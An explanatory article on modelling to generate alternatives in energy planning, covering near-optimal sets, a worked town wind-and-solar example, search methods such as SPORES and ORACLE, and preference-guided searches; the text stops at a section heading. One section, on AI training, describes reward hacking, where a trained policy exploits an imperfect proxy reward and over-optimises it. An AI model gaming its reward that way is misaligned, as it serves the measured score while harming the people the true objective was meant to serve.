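# Offering people several near-optimal solutions instead of one optimum, as a guard against over-optimising an imperfect reward

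## What problem does offering several near-optimal solutions address?

Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) uses an optimisation model to produce several good but different solutions for people to compare, instead of the one solution that scores best. Researchers at the University of Illinois developed it from 1979 onwards for problems such as land use and wastewater treatment, and energy-system modellers took it up in the 2010s. The difficulty it addresses is that a computer searches for the best solution to the problem as written, and the written problem usually leaves out things that people care about. The solution with the best score may then be a poor one for those who have to live with it. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same difficulty when they train a system to maximise a measurable score that stands in for what they want.

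### A town that needs power

Suppose a town needs 10 units of power. Wind costs 10 a unit and solar 10.5, and the town's planners have to decide how much of each to build. The *objective* is the quantity they want to minimise (or, in other problems, maximise), here total cost. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan has to meet, here that wind and solar together supply 10 units. Plans that meet all the constraints are *feasible*, and the *optimum* is the feasible plan that does best on the objective. Here the optimum is all wind, which costs 100. All solar costs 105, and every mix costs something in between.

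The *slack* is how much worse than the optimum a plan may score and still count as near-optimal, usually a percentage. The *near-optimal set* holds every feasible plan whose score lies within the slack. With a slack of 5% the ceiling is 105, so the town's near-optimal set contains every possible mix. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, give the general form for models of whole energy systems. A plan x is a long list of decisions, c lists what each costs, Ax ≤ b collects the constraints, and ν* is the cost of the optimum. With slack ε, a plan belongs to the near-optimal set if

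Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)ν*.

*Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) reports that energy modellers mostly set the slack between 2% and 20%. The support for that range is thin, consisting of historical evidence from Britain and some pilot studies with real stakeholders.

Now suppose that the turbines make noise, and that the harm equals 0.2 times the square of the units of wind, because only the first few turbines can stand far from any house. The *true objective* is everything the people affected want, whether or not it is in the model. Noise is an *unmodelled objective*, a part of the true objective that the cost function leaves out. With w units of wind, the modelled cost is 105 − 0.5w and the true cost is 105 − 0.5w + 0.2w². All wind, the model's optimum, therefore costs the town 120, more than any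 other feasible plan. All solar still costs 105, and the best mix, 1.25 units of wind and 8.75 of solar, costs about 104.7.

Suppose the planners show the residents a *menu* (the few solutions that the person choosing gets to see) containing only the two extremes. Residents who pick all solar save 15 of the 15.3 that a perfect model would have saved them. They only have to judge that a quiet town is worth paying 5 more for, without putting a number on noise.

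These figures favour the method. If the noise harm were less than 0.05 times the square of the wind, all wind would beat all solar even by the true objective, and the two-plan menu would not benefit the town. It would do no harm either, provided the residents judged correctly.

### Why the best plan can lie in the inferior region

The case for looking past the optimum goes back to the engineer E. Downey Brill. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) objected that analysts had built least-cost models hoping to obtain "the answer", and that such models were often not very useful. One reason was that people's trade-offs between goals need not be smooth, so a planning problem can have many local optima, which are plans better than any small variation of themselves but not necessarily the best overall. The more important reason was that a model may omit something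 important, in which case the best plan for the public may score worse than the optimum on everything the model does include. Brill concluded that planners should use optimisation to generate alternatives, to help people evaluate and elaborate them, and to prompt new ideas.

This argument describes what can happen and doesn't estimate how often it does. The modeller could add the missing objective, and for noise in one town that may well be the right answer. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, explained that this does not work in general because some issues are qualitative, some are unknown when the analyst builds the model, and some are known to the decision-makers, who have not revealed them. In energy planning, Hajikazemi and Steinke name political feasibility, social acceptance and local environmental damage as considerations that modellers rarely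 represent in full.

Another response to doubt about a model is to vary its inputs, such as prices and demand, and see how the optimum moves. This deals with *parametric uncertainty*, which is doubt about the numbers. A missing objective is a case of *structural uncertainty*, where the form of the model is wrong, and varying the numbers is a clumsy way to find a missing objective. In the town example, raising the price of wind from 10 to 10.4 leaves the optimum where it was, and raising it past 10.5 makes the optimum jump to all solar. Because modelled cost is a straight line in w, no price makes the truly best mix the sole optimum.

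However, the two kinds of uncertainty overlap. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, point out that one can equally well read the alternatives as optima under somewhat different costs. The all-solar plan, for example, is the cheapest for a town where wind has become slightly more expensive.

Brill also criticised *multi-objective* models, which were harder to fault because they already offered a remedy for minimising cost alone. In these models, the analyst keeps several objectives separate and computes a frontier of "noninferior" plans, those that can't be improved on one modelled objective without worsening another. A politician can then choose among these plans according to preference. But the frontier reflects only the objectives the analyst included, and a plan that is inferior on two modelled objectives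 may be the best one when a third is considered.

Suppose the town's planners add land use as a second modelled objective, and solar takes more land per unit than wind. An all-wind plan is then best on both cost and land, so it is the only plan on the frontier. As long as the extra land matters less to residents than the quiet, they would still want a mostly solar plan, but adding land use to the model has removed that plan from the list worth showing. DeCarolis (2021), in *Exploring Technology Pathways to Achieve Deep Decarbonization in the United States*, described the simplest case, in which a problem has two real objectives but the model includes only the first. The true optimum then lies in the region that the model ranks as suboptimal.

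The frontier also has practical problems. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) noted that planners have to state every objective mathematically, which is not always possible, that computing the whole frontier may be impractical with many more than two objectives, and that many plans along it hardly differ. An earlier method filtered the frontier for dissimilar plans, but it measured dissimilarity by the scores, so it would have treated two plans that build quite different things as duplicates if their scores were similar. Lombardi and colleagues are less critical of multi-objective optimisation, which they consider effective when the goals are few and clearly defined, but a poor fit when there are more than two or three or when people do not yet know their goals.

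### Almost equal in cost, far apart in what they build

Offering several near-optimal plans can help with an omitted objective only if the plans differ enough to give people a real choice. Brill and colleagues argued in 1982 that a mathematical planning problem often has many solutions that are nearly the same on the modelled issues but specify drastically different decisions, and that some of these may be much better than others on the issues left out of the model. They tried this on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, using a procedure they named Hop, Skip and Jump, which seeks new solutions that differ from the earlier ones. The resulting plans met the targets for the modelled objectives but laid out the land in very different patterns.

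Lombardi and colleagues have since used six energy-modelling studies, covering individual European countries, the western United States and the European energy system, to measure how far a technology's capacity could move from its level in the cheapest plan. Allowing plans to cost just 2% more let wind capacity shift by up to 47%, and solar by up to 68%, of the total renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. These are the largest shifts in the six studies, so they don't describe a typical alternative. They still support describing such problems as *flat* near the optimum, meaning that large changes in what gets built make very little difference to the total cost.

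When plans cost nearly the same, the single optimum is a weak guide even for someone who cares only about cost. Forecasts of what a turbine or a solar panel will cost over several decades are surely off by more than 2%, so a choice between plans whose costs differ by 2% depends largely on forecast errors. Because the costs are so close, a community that dislikes turbines, or that wants its wind farms spread out rather than crowded onto the windiest few sites, can often get what it wants for a small premium. People shown only the least-cost plan wouldn't learn this.

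Near-optimal alternatives are not necessarily better than the optimum by the true objective. Two plans can differ in every detail and be equally unpopular, so the difference between their decisions is only a proxy for differences in unmodelled merit. Modellers use this proxy because they can measure it, whereas unmodelled merit is by definition something they cannot measure.

### What a perfect chooser gains

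Some of the benefit follows logically from the fact that the near-optimal set always includes the optimum, which satisfies the constraints and lies within any slack, even zero. Someone who picks from the set and judges perfectly by the true objective will pass over the optimum only for something better, so they never do worse than a planner who was given the optimum alone. Since no member of the set costs more than (1 + ε) times the minimum, they also give up at most the slack on the modelled score.

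The same holds for a menu, with the further condition that the menu includes the optimum. If the town's turbines are silent after all and the menu offers only all solar and an even split, the best available choice costs 102.5, whereas the plain optimum would have cost 100.

The guarantee puts no figure on the gain, which depends on where the unmodelled harm falls and on how much slack the planners allow. In the town, each percentage point of slack lets the residents replace two more units of wind:

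| Slack | Least wind allowed (units) | Best true cost within the slack | Saving compared with all wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 120.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 8 | 113.8 | 6.2 |
| 2% | 6 | 109.2 | 10.8 |
| 3% | 4 | 106.2 | 13.8 |
| 4% | 2 | 104.8 | 15.2 |
| 5% | 0 | 104.7 | 15.3 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the first two or three percentage points, because the harm grows with the square of the amount of wind power. If the residents instead objected to the first turbine as much as to all ten, only the full 5% would help them.

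The guarantee depends entirely on the chooser being a perfect judge. The slack limits how much any chooser can lose on the modelled score, but it doesn't limit how much someone who misjudges can lose in reality. A resident who chose all solar without knowing that the panels would drain a wetland could stay within the 5% and still leave the town far worse off than the optimum would have.

### The same gap in AI training

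The corresponding terms for AI come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the system's policy before developers optimise it against the reward. Developers commonly keep a copy of it and penalise the new policy for drifting too far from it.

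The reward is usually a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks as the usual sources of this score, and describes the true objective as not directly observed. Designers choose proxies with care. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars that regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But training can produce driving that is far from normal, and the correlation may no longer hold.

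Some proxies leave out an objective, as a least-cost plan does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a simulated pandemic in which the true reward counts infections, political cost and the disruption of changing the rules, but the proxy omits political cost. A policy that scores high on the proxy because of such an error, but poorly on the true objective, is an *exploit*. The town's all-wind plan is an exploit. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Researchers have measured this effect in trained systems.

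Applying the planners' remedy to AI would mean producing several policies that score almost equally well on the proxy but behave differently, and letting people choose among them. This is an inference from the planning work, whose evidence concerns power systems, sewers and land. The guarantee would still hold, since it requires only that the menu include the optimum and that the chooser judge perfectly. But perfect judgement is a much stronger assumption for AI policies, because a town's residents can read a whole plan and see how many turbines it contains, while a policy covers more situations than anyone could inspect.

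## How are the alternatives generated, and how is it known what was missed?

The town's near-optimal set is easy to describe because every plan in it is some mix of wind and solar. Working planning models are too large for anyone to write out their near-optimal sets in full. The European power model on which Hajikazemi and Steinke tested their method, for example, has about 2.7 million variables, most of which set how the system runs in each three-hour step of a year. Planners therefore solve such a model repeatedly, collecting one near-optimal plan each time. They need a way to make each new plan differ from the earlier ones, and a way to tell whether the collection leaves out something that people would have wanted.

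### The common form

Almost every method starts in the same way. The analyst finds the optimum's cost ν*, restricts the search to plans within the slack, and then minimises something other than cost. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, give the problem as

minimise wᵀz, subject to z = Sx, Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)ν*.

Here z is a short list of the decisions the planners want to explore, such as total wind capacity and total solar capacity, and the matrix S computes z by adding up the relevant entries of the full plan x. The vector w assigns a weight to each decision. A positive weight pushes the decision down, a negative weight pushes it up, and a weight of zero leaves it free. Cost now acts only as a ceiling, so a plan that costs 1% more than the optimum and one that costs 4.9% more count as equally good.

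Most methods differ only in how they choose the weights w. In the master's thesis *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, van de Laar (2025) compares the main methods by rewriting each as a rule for choosing w. The choice matters because each run takes about as long as solving the original model, which can take hours if the model is large.

Every method of this form minimises a weighted sum, and when the constraints are linear, the minimum always lies at a corner of the near-optimal set or ties with one. With 5% slack, the town's corners are the all-wind mix and the all-solar mix. So no choice of weights makes the truly best mix the only answer, just as no change in the price of wind does.

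### Hop, Skip and Jump

The oldest method penalises whatever the earlier plans used. After finding the optimum and setting the cost ceiling, the analyst gives a weight of 1 to every decision above zero in the optimum and 0 to the rest, then minimises the weighted sum. In the version that Turan and colleagues describe, each later run adds 1 to the weight of every decision that the latest plan used. DeCarolis and colleagues say to stop the search when new plans no longer differ significantly from the old ones.

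Suppose the town allows 2% slack, so the ceiling is 102. The optimum uses only wind, so wind gets a weight of 1 and solar a weight of 0. The search now looks for the plan with the least wind for at most 102, which is 6 units of wind and 4 of solar. Two plans have now used wind and one has used solar, so the weights become 2 and 1. Because the total is always 10 units, minimising twice the wind plus the solar again means building as little wind as possible. The search returns the same plan and stops, having found both ends of the near-optimal set.

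The rule is crude. It penalises one turbine as much as a thousand, although a variant corrects this by dividing each capacity by its maximum possible value. The runs also have to be done in sequence, because each run's weights depend on the previous result. The rule also favours building less whenever nothing forces a replacement. The town has to supply 10 units, so less wind means more solar, but other problems have no required total. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) looks for different ways to switch the lines of a power network on and off. In that problem, Hop, Skip and Jump tends to produce networks with fewer connections, while operators usually prefer spare paths. The paper therefore also considers the reverse rule, which rewards using lines that the previous solution switched off.

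### Random weights, and minimum and maximum

A simpler approach is to draw each weight at random between −1 and 1. Turan and colleagues argue that this works better than it sounds because, when there are many decisions, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, so the early runs reach different parts of the set. They add that with unlimited runs, the method reaches every corner. The runs are independent, so many computers can share them.

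Random search has no natural stopping point, however. The power-network study fixed the number of runs at 30 and drew the weights by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a fixed number of draws as widely as possible over the range of every weight. Another variant draws only the weights −1, 0 and 1. It eventually finds the extremes of each decision but is not guaranteed to find every corner.

*Variable minimum and maximum* is more systematic. It gives one decision a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 to find the least of that decision that any near-optimal plan can contain, then changes the 1 to −1 to find the most. With n decisions, this takes at most 2n runs. The results are exact for each decision taken alone, so they can settle whether a technology is indispensable. Kalweit, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal solutions for carbon capture, conversion, storage, and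 removal strategies*, combined such runs with random weights to study a carbon-neutral Europe. The cheapest plan included as much forest planting as the model allowed, but a plan costing 5% more could include almost none. Underground storage of carbon dioxide could not fall below 96 million tonnes a year, even with 5% more to spend.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that people may misread these ranges as meaning that every combination of values is available. In the town, wind or solar can fall to zero, but not both in the same plan.

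### SPORES: where as well as what

Moving every wind farm to another region leaves total wind capacity unchanged, so a search that weights only national totals can't distinguish the new plan from the old one. SPORES, short for "spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives", gives each technology in each place its own weight. It combines the penalties used in Hop, Skip and Jump with pushes towards minimum and maximum capacity.

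Suppose the town could put its turbines on a hill for 10 a unit or along the shore for 10.2, and that the slack is 5%. The optimum puts 10 units on the hill. One SPORES run might give both sites a weight of −0.5 to push wind up, and add a penalty of 1 for the hill because the optimum filled it. The hill then has a net weight of 0.5, the shore −0.5 and solar 0. The weighted sum is lowest with all 10 units along the shore, at a cost of 102. This plan is still all wind, but it puts no turbines on the hill, and residents near the hill might well care more about that than about the total cost.

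This detail makes the set of alternatives much larger. *What is redundant and what is not?* (2022), which builds on SPORES, describes their number as practically infinite and concludes that no realistic amount of computing can find every combination of technologies and places. Lombardi and colleagues add that the penalties that work best for spreading plans over a map differ from those that work best for national totals. An analyst therefore has to decide before starting which kind of difference matters, although later versions of the method also let people's preferences steer the search.

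### Which of these searches finds the most

The oldest of these methods hasn't done best in comparisons. In *Measuring exploration*, Lau, Patankar and Jenkins (2024) tested four existing methods on artificial problems with up to 100 dimensions and on a three-zone power model covering every hour of a year. The random-weights method explored the near-optimal set most broadly, while the minimum-and-maximum method found the most extreme plans. The two were equally fast. Lau and colleagues recommend combining them, as Kalweit and colleagues later did.

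It also recommends putting the weights on what gets built rather than on how much electricity each plant generates. Weighting generation can produce solutions in which plants run wastefully because this improves the new objective, and those solutions no longer describe how anyone would operate the system.

A ranking of this kind shows which method does better with a given number of runs, but an analyst who has just finished 200 runs can't tell from it whether an important plan is still missing.

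### Filling in the set between the corners

All the weighted searches return corners or edges of the near-optimal set, but people may prefer a plan in between. In many models the set is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two plans in the set is also in the set, so the analyst can supply such a plan without another run. For example, one eighth of the all-wind plan plus seven eighths of the all-solar plan gives 1.25 units of wind and 8.75 of solar, the mix that the weights could not single out. It costs 104.4 before noise, which is under the ceiling of 105.

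In a linear model, every plan between two plans that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, because the constraints are straight lines or flat planes. Lau, Wang and colleagues use this property to produce new plans in seconds or less by averaging plans that a slower search has already found. The capacities in an averaged plan are exact. Its operating cost is an upper limit, since the new system could probably run more cheaply than an average of the old schedules. Other operating results, such as emissions, are possible values but not necessarily the ones that would occur.

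The *convex hull* of a set of plans is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and it consists of every weighted average of those plans. *Modelling All Alternatives* is a method that builds this hull in steps. It first finds the minimum and maximum of each decision and draws the hull around the resulting plans. For each flat face of the hull, it then uses the direction perpendicular to that face as the next set of weights and searches for a near-optimal plan further out. New plans enlarge the hull, and the process repeats until the volume stops growing. The analyst then samples plans from inside the hull. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters, 2025) used this method to study how Belgium could import hydrogen from Morocco. With five decisions and a slack of 10%, it produced about a million designs.

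The method works only for short lists of decisions, because the number of faces can grow extremely fast. According to Turan and colleagues, the time to compute the hull of m points in n dimensions grows as m to the power of n/2 (rounded down). With eight decisions, doubling the number of points can multiply the time by 16. Turan and colleagues put the practical limit at about eight decisions, and Hajikazemi and Steinke put it at about ten.

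The stopping rule is also weaker than it looks, because a hull can stop growing either because it fills the near-optimal set or because the search is no longer exploring useful directions. In tests by Turan and colleagues, the volumes found by several methods levelled off after about 50 runs, but at different sizes. Hop, Skip and Jump found such a small volume that its growth was also tiny, so the rule would have made the least thorough search appear finished.

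### How ORACLE bounds what was missed

A hull only shows which plans are certainly available. To know what is missing, the analyst also needs to know which plans are certainly unavailable, and each run provides that information too. For example, if a run that minimises wind returns a plan with 6 units of it, no near-optimal plan has less than 6. In general, a run with weights w that returns the plan z₁ proves that every near-optimal plan z satisfies wᵀz ≥ wᵀz₁.

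ORACLE, the method that Turan and colleagues introduced, uses both kinds of information. The *inner approximation* is the convex hull of the plans found so far, and the *outer approximation* is everything that no run has yet ruled out. The near-optimal set lies between them. ORACLE then measures the gap as

d = the maximum, over all points p in the outer approximation, of the distance from p to the nearest point of the inner approximation.

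The distance between two points is the largest difference in any single decision, so d measures how much the search could have missed in the same units as the decisions. If d is 1 gigawatt, every near-optimal plan, found or not, is within 1 gigawatt of some plan in the inner approximation on each explored decision.

The method also uses the gap to decide where to look next. It takes the point of the outer approximation furthest from the inner one and searches for the near-optimal plan closest to that point. The plan it finds enlarges the inner approximation. If the point was not near-optimal, the search also yields a constraint that excludes it, which shrinks the outer approximation.

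The town example can show this if we add a third source of power, gas, which costs 11 a unit and supplies whatever wind and solar do not. A plan with w units of wind and s of solar then costs 110 − w − 0.5s. With 5% slack, it is near-optimal if w + 0.5s is at least 5 and w + s is at most 10. The search starts by finding the minimum and maximum of wind and of solar. Both can range from 0 to 10, so the outer approximation starts as a square. Suppose these first runs return only the all-wind and all-solar plans. The inner approximation then starts as the line between them.

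| Step | Furthest point (wind, solar) | Gap | Closest near-optimal plan | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 5 | 3.3, 3.3 | w + 0.5s ≥ 5 |
| 2 | 10, 10 | 5 | 5, 5 | w + s ≤ 10 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 1.7 | 5, 0 | none needed |
| 4 | none | 0 | – | – |

In the first step, the point with no wind or solar is all gas, which costs 110 and is above the ceiling. The closest affordable plan uses a third of each source. The second step rules out plans that supply more than the town needs. The third finds a plan that is half wind and half gas, which closes the gap. Hop, Skip and Jump would have found the same three corners with two runs after the optimum, but it could not have shown that there were no others.

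### The Swiss test

Turan and colleagues compared ORACLE with five other methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. They allowed 10% slack and explored six capacities: solar, onshore wind, nuclear, gas with and without carbon capture, and coal with carbon capture. ORACLE reduced the gap to 1 gigawatt after 30 iterations and to 0.1 gigawatts after 144. None of the other methods reached 1 gigawatt within 200 iterations. Three of them (random weights, minimum and maximum, and the variant with weights of −1, 0 and 1) reduced the gap from about 40 gigawatts to about 4.5. SPORES improved quickly and then stalled, and Hop, Skip and Jump barely improved.

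These figures understate how well the simple methods did, because they combine what a method failed to find with what it failed to rule out. Once ORACLE had mapped the set, Turan and colleagues measured how far each method's hull was from it. For the random-weights and minimum-and-maximum methods, the true distance was only about 0.8 gigawatts. Those searches had found nearly everything, but an analyst who relied on them alone could have shown only that they were within about 4.5 gigawatts of the full set.

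Hop, Skip and Jump missed a design for Switzerland that ORACLE found within the 10% slack, with large amounts of wind, gas and solar power. The design was far from anything in the Hop, Skip and Jump collection, whose plans suggested that a Switzerland with a lot of wind power should build neither gas nor solar. Planners who saw only that collection could have wrongly told the public that it had to choose among the three.

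The minimum-and-maximum search also missed a design, one with moderate amounts of solar, wind, gas and gas with carbon capture. The closest of its 200 plans had a lot of wind and no solar. Here, averaging plans would have mostly solved the problem, because every near-optimal design lies within about 0.8 gigawatts of the plans' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Part of the apparent search failure therefore comes from not using convexity after the search.

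Once the gap closes, generating new plans takes almost no computation, because the analyst can use the two approximations instead of the full model. The analyst can then build a menu from plans spread evenly over the set, or from a handful that differ from one another as much as possible.

### G-ORACLE and larger models

The Swiss model was convenient because it takes less than a minute to solve. After about 100 iterations, ORACLE's own calculations became the slowest part. Finding the furthest point is a nested problem, since each candidate in the outer approximation has its own nearest point in the inner one. ORACLE converts this into a single problem with yes-or-no variables, which increase in number with every plan found.

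Hajikazemi and Steinke later removed this bottleneck with a geometric shortcut. The distance to a convex shape is a convex function, and a convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. This is why all three far points in the town example were corners of the outer approximation. G-ORACLE therefore lists the corners, measures the distance from each and takes the largest. Most of these distances stay the same when a new plan is added, and a quick check avoided recomputing them in almost 99% of cases.

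The test used eight capacities, six for generation and two for storage, in the European model with 5% slack. G-ORACLE took at most 7 seconds to find the next far point. The same step in ORACLE took about 12% longer with each iteration and passed 8 hours at iteration 94. At every iteration that both completed, the two methods gave the same gap size to within a tiny rounding error.

G-ORACLE finished after 247 iterations, when the gap was down to 4% of each capacity's range. That is coarser than the Swiss result. Onshore wind could range from 236 to 535 gigawatts, so 4% is about 12 gigawatts. For ordinary fixed solar panels, it is about 44 gigawatts. The full run is also still slow, because each iteration solves the European model twice. At the median times that Hajikazemi and Steinke report, 247 iterations take about 27 hours.

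The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but one version of the software lost many corners to rounding errors and got the gap wrong in 66 iterations. Every error was an underestimate, which could end the search too early, though none exceeded a third of a percentage point. The version the paper recommends did not have this problem. The number of corners may become a limit in models with more decisions. The test ended with about 139,000, far below the theoretical maximum of 2.7 billion for that many constraints, but it covered only one model.

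### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee needs a convex model, but many real decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to build a reactor or close a power line. If a town can build one reactor or none, the average of the two plans contains half a reactor. The inner approximation would include plans that nobody can build, and a small gap would no longer show that the analyst had found the real options. Weighted searches can still produce alternatives for such problems, but without proof that nothing important is missing. Chang (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Environmental Planning Problems*, did so for a wastewater system with whole-number decisions, and the power-network study did so for line switching. Training a neural network is not a convex problem either, so the search for diverse AI policies needs other methods.

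The guarantee also assumes that the cost function is correct. If solar turns out to cost 10.6 a unit instead of 10.5, the all-solar plan costs 106 and falls outside the town's 5% slack, and the set ORACLE mapped is wrong. A small gap is evidence that the search missed little, but not that the costs are right, so some modellers compute the set under several cost assumptions and look for plans that belong to all of them.

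The guarantee covers only the decisions the analyst chose to explore. The European test added up each technology over 34 countries, so two plans with the same eight totals count as the same point even if one puts its wind farms in Spain and the other in Denmark. Full coverage therefore helps with an unmodelled objective only if the chosen decisions largely determine how well a plan does on it. The town's noise depended on the total amount of wind power, so exploring that total was enough. If it had depended on which hill the turbines stood on, the search could have missed the only plan residents would accept, even with a gap of zero. Tracking all eight technologies separately in each country would mean 272 decisions, while the published tests of ORACLE and G-ORACLE have six and eight.

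To choose the decisions, the analyst therefore has to judge what people might care about, which the model's builders misjudged when they left an objective out. The analyst's judgement is easier, though, because they only have to suspect that the location of turbines could matter, not know whom it bothers or by how much.

A different objection, from Van de Laar, is that covering the set evenly can fill a menu with pointless plans. Suppose the cheapest plan spends €10 million on renewables and €10 million on fossil fuels. A plan that spends €15 million and €6 million costs 5% more in total and trades some fossil fuels for more renewables. A plan that spends €10.5 million on each also costs 5% more, but only adds spending on both. Van de Laar proposes judging a method by how many of its plans are not worse than another plan on every decision, and found that established methods produce fewer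 of these than a method designed to find them. The proposal assumes that people would rather have less of everything. But a town worried about blackouts may want the extra capacity, and a model that leaves out reliability could make a useful plan look wasteful.

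## How do people's choices steer the next search?

In all of these searches, the analyst chooses which decisions to vary before consulting the people who will live with the result. If the analyst guesses wrong, those people can reject every plan, but the search is already over. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, therefore propose using people's reactions to a first set of designs to direct a second search.

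*Preference elicitation* means using people's choices, rankings or answers to learn what they want. Planners can do this after showing people a first menu of solutions and then search again, or they can interview people before the first search.

### Searching again around the favourites

Lombardi and Pfenninger took the first route with a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal. The model covers electricity, heat, transport and industry, and can place wind and solar in 18 regions. They allowed 10% slack and began with an ordinary SPORES search, which varies both what is built and where. Of the 260 designs it produced, 80 came from runs that only searched for designs unlike the earlier ones, and 180 came from runs that also maximised or minimised one of nine assets, such as offshore wind or batteries.

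In the next step, people browse the designs and pick their favourites. They don't have to give reasons. A program takes the five most popular designs and compares the capacities in each with the averages over all 260. If a capacity is more than 15% above its average, the program marks it as desired, and if it is more than 15% below, as undesired. The new search keeps the same cost ceiling and minimises

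a × (penalty for repeating earlier designs) + b × (undesired capacity) − c × (desired capacity),

where a, b and c set how strongly each part counts. Lombardi and Pfenninger set up six such searches, one for each favourite and one that combined the marked features of all five, leaving out any that contradicted each other. Each search produced 45 designs, for a total of 270. They kept this close to the original 260 so that the two sets would take about the same computing effort.

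The program can mark features that nobody mentioned. One favourite design represented the wish to rely little on hydrogen. The program marked electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, as undesired, and solar farms and extra power lines as desired. Lombardi and Pfenninger regard these as complementary features that would have been hard to guess from the wish. They could also be accidents of the one design that represented that wish.

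In the town example, such an accident can mislead the search. Suppose the menu offers all hill wind for 100, all shore wind for 102, and all solar for 105. Residents who only want to protect the hill pick shore wind, the cheaper of the two plans that do so. Each source averages 3.3 units over the three plans, so the program marks shore wind as desired and hill wind and solar as undesired. The next search then pushes solar down, although the residents have nothing against it. A larger first menu or several favourites from the same people would make this less likely.

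### What the Portuguese test measured

Lombardi and Pfenninger simulated the choices in this test rather than asking real people to make them. They assumed five preferences, which they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal: few energy imports, wind farms not concentrated in one region, little new infrastructure, little central planning, and little hydrogen. For each preference, they took the 10% of designs that best satisfied it, picked one at random, and gave it to the program as a favourite.

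They then scored every design on all five wishes with equal weights and counted those within 25% of the highest score in either set. About 1% of the original designs (roughly three) came that close, compared with about 18% of the new ones (nearly fifty). Many of these new designs came from the search that combined features from all five favourites. Among the high scorers in the original set, even the design with the least concentrated wind power put most of its onshore turbines in two regions. The least concentrated high scorer in the new set spread them much more evenly and did about as well on the other wishes.

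Some improvement was to be expected, because the same wishes determined both the favourites and the scores. It was still a real test in one respect, because the program had to infer those wishes from only five designs. But the task was easy, because each simulated person had picked a design that suited them and the analysts could calculate every wish from the model's output. A wish that the model can't express, such as keeping a view, might leave no trace in the capacities for the program to find.

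A smaller share of designs met the wish for little new infrastructure in the new set than in the original one. This happened because the search can only push capacities up or down, and pushing them to extremes tends to produce systems that build a lot overall. The original set had its 80 designs from runs without any such push. Lombardi and Pfenninger also tried a threshold of 10% instead of 15%, so that the program marked more features and pushed each of them less. The share of designs with little new infrastructure recovered to just under its original level, but fewer designs now met the wish for little central planning. They found no objective basis for the threshold and recommend calibrating it beforehand, for instance with a simulated test like this one.

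The new set is also less diverse overall, because it concentrates on features inferred from people's favourites. If someone's preferred plan was missing from the first set, they had no suitable favourite to pick, and the second search may well move further from what they wanted. Planners can limit the damage by offering the original designs alongside the new ones.

### Asking people before the search

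In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) asked people about their objectives before generating any plans. Their case was the Ruhr University in Bochum, Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and has to decarbonise by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, technical staff, students, energy experts, suppliers and a climate group. From the interviews they listed 11 measurable attributes. Some were costs, but others would not normally appear in an energy model, such as the number of staff needed, the regulatory burden, the campus space used and the number of truck deliveries.

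To make the search follow these attributes, Bergup and colleagues sorted the technologies into groups. For each attribute, a *driver* group holds technologies that raise it a lot, and an *avoider* group holds technologies that hardly raise it. For truck deliveries, the drivers are the wood-pellet boiler and the plant that burns biological waste. The search pushes a whole group up or down, or pushes the drivers one way and the avoiders the other. One attribute, the diversity of energy sources, had no groups because it depends on the whole mix of technologies. With five levels of slack from 1% to 30%, and some conventional runs that varied one technology at a time, the search produced 690 plans besides the cheapest one.

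The grouped runs covered a clearly wider range of investment cost, staff, technical burden and campus space than the conventional runs. But for all four attributes, the grouped runs varied how much capacity to build, while the conventional runs varied only how much energy each technology generated. There were also only 130 conventional runs. Some of the wider range may therefore come from the choice of variable or the number of runs, rather than from the interviews.

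A second round of interviews measured how much each attribute mattered to each person. Twelve people took part, two of them answering jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. Bergup and colleagues then scored every plan for every person with the formula

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … )^(1/γ).

Here v₁ is how satisfied the person would be with the plan on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is that attribute's weight. The number γ sets how far a good result on one attribute can make up for a bad result on another. When γ is 1, the score is an ordinary weighted average. Most of the people interviewed rejected the trade-offs this implied, so Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2. For example, if two attributes are equally important, a plan with satisfactions of 1 and 0.1 averages 0.55, while a plan with 0.5 on both averages 0.5. With γ at 0.2, the first plan's score drops to 0.36 and the second's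 stays at 0.5.

### Where the Bochum group agreed

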